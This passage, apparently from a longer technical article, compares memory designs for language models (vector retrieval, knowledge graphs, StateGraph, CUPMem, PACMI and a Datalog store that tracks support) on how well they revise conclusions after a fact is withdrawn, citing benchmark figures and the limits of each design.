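Language models often mishandle a withdrawn fact even when everything they need is in the prompt. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten open models on choosing a candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. The models always chose correctly at first. After the priority was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when another candidate should now win, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate also had the highest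 score and should have stayed the winner. Brief written reasoning raised the lower figure to 74.5%. The models tended to discard a conclusion when one of its reasons was withdrawn, even if the remaining facts still supported it, whereas a Datalog store would keep it.

Zomer's account is one engineer's report on a tool he built himself, but other researchers have compared similar designs with ordinary memories. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, developed StateGraph, which has to discover the links between stored statements. For each possible link, it asks a language model whether one statement would still hold if the other were no longer true. The researchers tested how well different systems found the conclusions that had lost their support. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged conclusions that were right with the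 share of affected conclusions that the system found:

| System | One link away | Two links away | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector retrieval | 20.8 | 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |

The second row matters most for the diagnosis, because a model with the whole history has all the information StateGraph has. The growing gap suggests that recording dependencies helps most when the consequences are several steps away. But the scores come from only 40 cases, which the researchers wrote themselves, and they did not record how many times they ran each system.

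The advantage was small on broader tests of memory. *LongMemEval* has 500 questions about long chat histories, and updated facts are only one of its five topics. StateGraph scored 53.9% on it and Mem0 scored 51.3%.

Another system by some of the same researchers shows why each part should be tested separately. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, supplied the correct links in advance, and their system answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 74% for vector retrieval. Most of the improvement came from checking whether a question assumed something out of date, since accuracy fell to 83% without that check. When they stopped changes from spreading along the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance. Each case had six memories and the prompt held five entries, so the model could usually see the evidence anyway.

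*PACMI* also found that when a language model rewrote old entries in place, it could answer only 42% of questions about the past, because the old values were gone. A good store therefore has to keep a record of facts that used to be true.

### How the designs compare on the five marks

None of these designs adds the fifth mark, a tie to the world, but they differ on the other four.

| Design | Own unit for each concept or fact | Same fact however someone asks | Consequences follow a change | Inference by rule |
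|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layer | Slots, but training decides what they hold | Not guaranteed | No | No |
| Engram | Rows, which unrelated phrases share | No, lookup depends on the phrase | No | No |
| Text retrieval | Passages, which may hold many facts | Usually, if the search finds the passage | Only if the model works them out | Only by the model |
| Knowledge graph | Yes | Yes, in both directions | Only with added rules | Only with added rules |
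| Datalog store that tracks support | Yes | Yes, in both directions | Yes, for recorded facts and rules | Yes |

The knowledge graph's row explains much of the disappointing evidence. Systems such as Zep store separate facts but don't necessarily record which conclusions rest on them. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a similar limitation in A-MEM, which links related notes but specifies no way to retire an old fact or connect a conclusion to its premises. Knowing that two notes are related is of little help in deciding whether one can be true without the other.

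### What the model still has to do

The "yes" entries in the table apply only to what is already in the store, and a language model usually has to add it. If a debugger's output suggests that A may point to B and the model records this as a fact, Lemmalog will apply a valid rule and reach a false conclusion. Zomer acknowledges that the program can't prevent such errors. Links are even harder to extract than facts, because people rarely state them. StateGraph's final links had an F1 score of only 61.7 against the correct ones. StateGraph used the same language model to propose and check links, so one mistake could pass both stages.

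The model must also decide what to look up. A database can answer "Which country has Paris as its capital?" only if something turns the question into the right query. For a question about a commute, the model must infer that the user's health might matter. CUPMem identifies some of these connections when it stores a fact, using a fixed list of attributes and the ways they may affect one another. Its designers had to write that list for everyday life, and a medical or legal memory would need a different one.

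Finally, the model has to reason over what it retrieves from memory. Extra instructions help only a little. Park and colleagues withdrew some of the evidence and told five models to review the rest before answering again. Across four tasks, this instruction raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning on examples of withdrawn evidence helped much more on the task the models had practised, but it improved performance on other tasks only modestly and unevenly.
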